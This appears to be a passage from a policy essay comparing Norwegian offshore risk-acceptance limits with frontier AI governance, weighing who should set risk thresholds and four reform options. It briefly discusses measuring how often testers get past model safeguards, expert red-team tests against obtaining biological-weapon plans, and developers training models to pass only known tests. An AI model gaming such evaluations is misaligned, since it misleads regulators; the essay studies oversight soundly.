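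The Norwegian warning about numbers therefore applies fully to loss of control and less to cyberattacks. It does not apply in the same way to figures a company can measure directly. If testers make 10,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and 100 succeed, the success rate is 1%. A limit on that rate would work much like a Norwegian requirement for a certain class of fire wall, because an inspector could check it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the rate measures only how well the safeguards withstand the kinds of attack the testers tried.

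### What protects people when the company's limit is weak

Weak FAR limits seem to have done limited harm in Norway, partly because people there do not rely on them alone. AI developers have much less to rely on besides their limits.

| In Norway | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Decades of data on accidents, leaks and near misses | Reports of serious incidents under new laws, and voluntary databases that are hard to combine |
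| The state's 10⁻⁴ design limit | None; limits on computing power mainly determine which developers the rules cover |
| Fixed requirements, such as free-fall lifeboats | Mainly procedures, such as evaluations, outside assessment and monitoring after release |
| A standing duty to reduce risk | No general duty in the European Code or the state laws |
| State approval of the development plan | None; the company decides whether to train and release a model |
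| Participation by unions and employees | Legal protection for employees who raise concerns, for example in California |

AI developers have no state-set design limit, and this may be the difference that matters most. Norwegian engineers could use the 10⁻⁴ criterion to argue for a safer layout, but an AI safety team that wants a release delayed can appeal only to its employer's framework, which the employer can rewrite.

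Approval would also have to come before a model is released. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. The Norwegian authorities approve a development plan while the platform is still a proposal. The equivalent for AI would be approval before a large training run, although at that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

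Union participation is harder to transfer. Offshore workers have the knowledge and the motive to question a weak limit. The people at risk from AI are mostly members of the public who have never seen the company's tests. Employees can report problems, but they do not represent those people, and some may own shares that would lose value if the company delayed a model. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every developer a score of zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Some researchers have proposed panels that include the public and other affected groups.

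### Who should set the limits

The first argument for giving developers a leading role is that they have more information than a regulator and have it earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point and adds that some of what developers know may be hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share it. The science is also immature, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) says it is still unclear what regulators should require of frontier developers. A company can revise a threshold within weeks of discovering that it measures the wrong thing, while Norway has kept the wording of Section 9 unchanged since 2018.

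The American government has given self-regulation some support. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies published a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

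*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. Such a body could prevent each company from being the judge of its own models. But if its members also chose the limits, they could agree on weak ones, much as Norwegian operators settled on the same FAR limit without one.

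Developers' knowledge is a reason to let them carry out the analysis, but it gives them no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Their knowledge is also incomplete. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about who might misuse a model and where society is vulnerable, so neither developers nor governments can estimate the risk well alone.

Those who want governments to set the limits argue mainly from legitimacy and incentives. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define risk limits, and that companies should at least do so in the meantime. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues for making AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The most concrete proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), under which American agencies would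 define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is modeled on the official categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which is very little time when experts still disagree about how to connect a model's abilities with actual harm. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international review of the evidence, found that many company frameworks do not make that connection explicitly. A regulator in a hurry might copy the companies' thresholds, which would make them official without giving them a better basis.

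A government would also need enough expertise to check the results. Koessler and colleagues expect this to take a lot of effort, and the regulator may have to make its own risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues cite aviation as an industry where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but they do not say who should set it for AI. They name developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public as best placed to help tie AI criteria to actual harms.

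A government can decide how much risk the public should bear without knowing how to train a model. Developers can then propose thresholds and safeguards that keep the risk within that limit, and outside experts can check their reasoning. This division of work would correct the incentives that worry Abrahamsen and Aven while still using what the developers know.

### The four reform options as AI rules

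**Principles only.** This is the weakest of the four options for AI. It would replace required thresholds with general duties and a reasoned argument that each model is safe (a safety case). Aven's group considers numerical limits indefensible when knowledge is weak, which favours this option. But an AI regulator would struggle to refute a company's broad argument about a new technology, and the company would have a strong financial interest in the conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Norway could at least fall back on fixed technical requirements.

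**A few state limits.** The Norwegian version of this option can include a requirement that platforms withstand specified accidents. An AI regulator could likewise start by requiring safeguards to withstand specified attacks, rather than by limiting the probability of catastrophe. For example, a team of experts with 1,000 hours and a defined set of tools should not be able to obtain a working plan for a biological weapon. The regulator could repeat the test, and a company could not pass by changing its own framework. Companies might train their models to resist only the attacks in the test, so the regulator would have to keep some of them secret and update them often. This option best addresses the conflict between the company's interests and society's, but it requires a capable public testing body.

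**Today's rule with reasons.** The European Code already resembles this option, because companies write their own criteria and must justify them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds that the AI Office still has to rely on companies' own definitions, which are hard to compare. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. This would let outsiders see those choices while leaving companies free to make them.

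Zhu would also require companies to list every change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. California's requirement to give reasons for changes may not be enough. Companies' announcements did not fully identify 60% of substantive changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. These figures come from only eight revisions, so they cannot show that the law had no effect. Governments could introduce both proposals quickly. The proposals would make weak limits easier to see but leave companies' incentives largely unchanged.

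**Tightening limits.** A schedule for lowering capability thresholds would do little, because developers are already reaching the current ones. Tightening makes more sense for safeguards. For example, the permitted success rate for a standard set of attacks could start at 1% and halve every year, reaching 0.125% after three years. Nobody knows whether developers could keep to such a schedule while attackers also improve, and the 2023 Norwegian assessment found that tightening limits over time suits familiar technology better than new technology.

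The more useful part of this option is Vinnem's proposal that the Norwegian authorities approve a company's limits as part of its development plan. An AI regulator could similarly approve a developer's thresholds and planned safeguards before a large training run. Weakening them later would require new approval, so the developer could no longer loosen a threshold on its own just as a model approached it.

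A sensible order would be to require reasons and lists of changes now, add approval before large training runs, and introduce state-set limits for safeguards as reliable tests become available. Approval also requires a regulator that checks what companies tell it. An AI agency that relied on a developer's own test results could repeat the Norwegian regulator's mistake with the Goliat platform.
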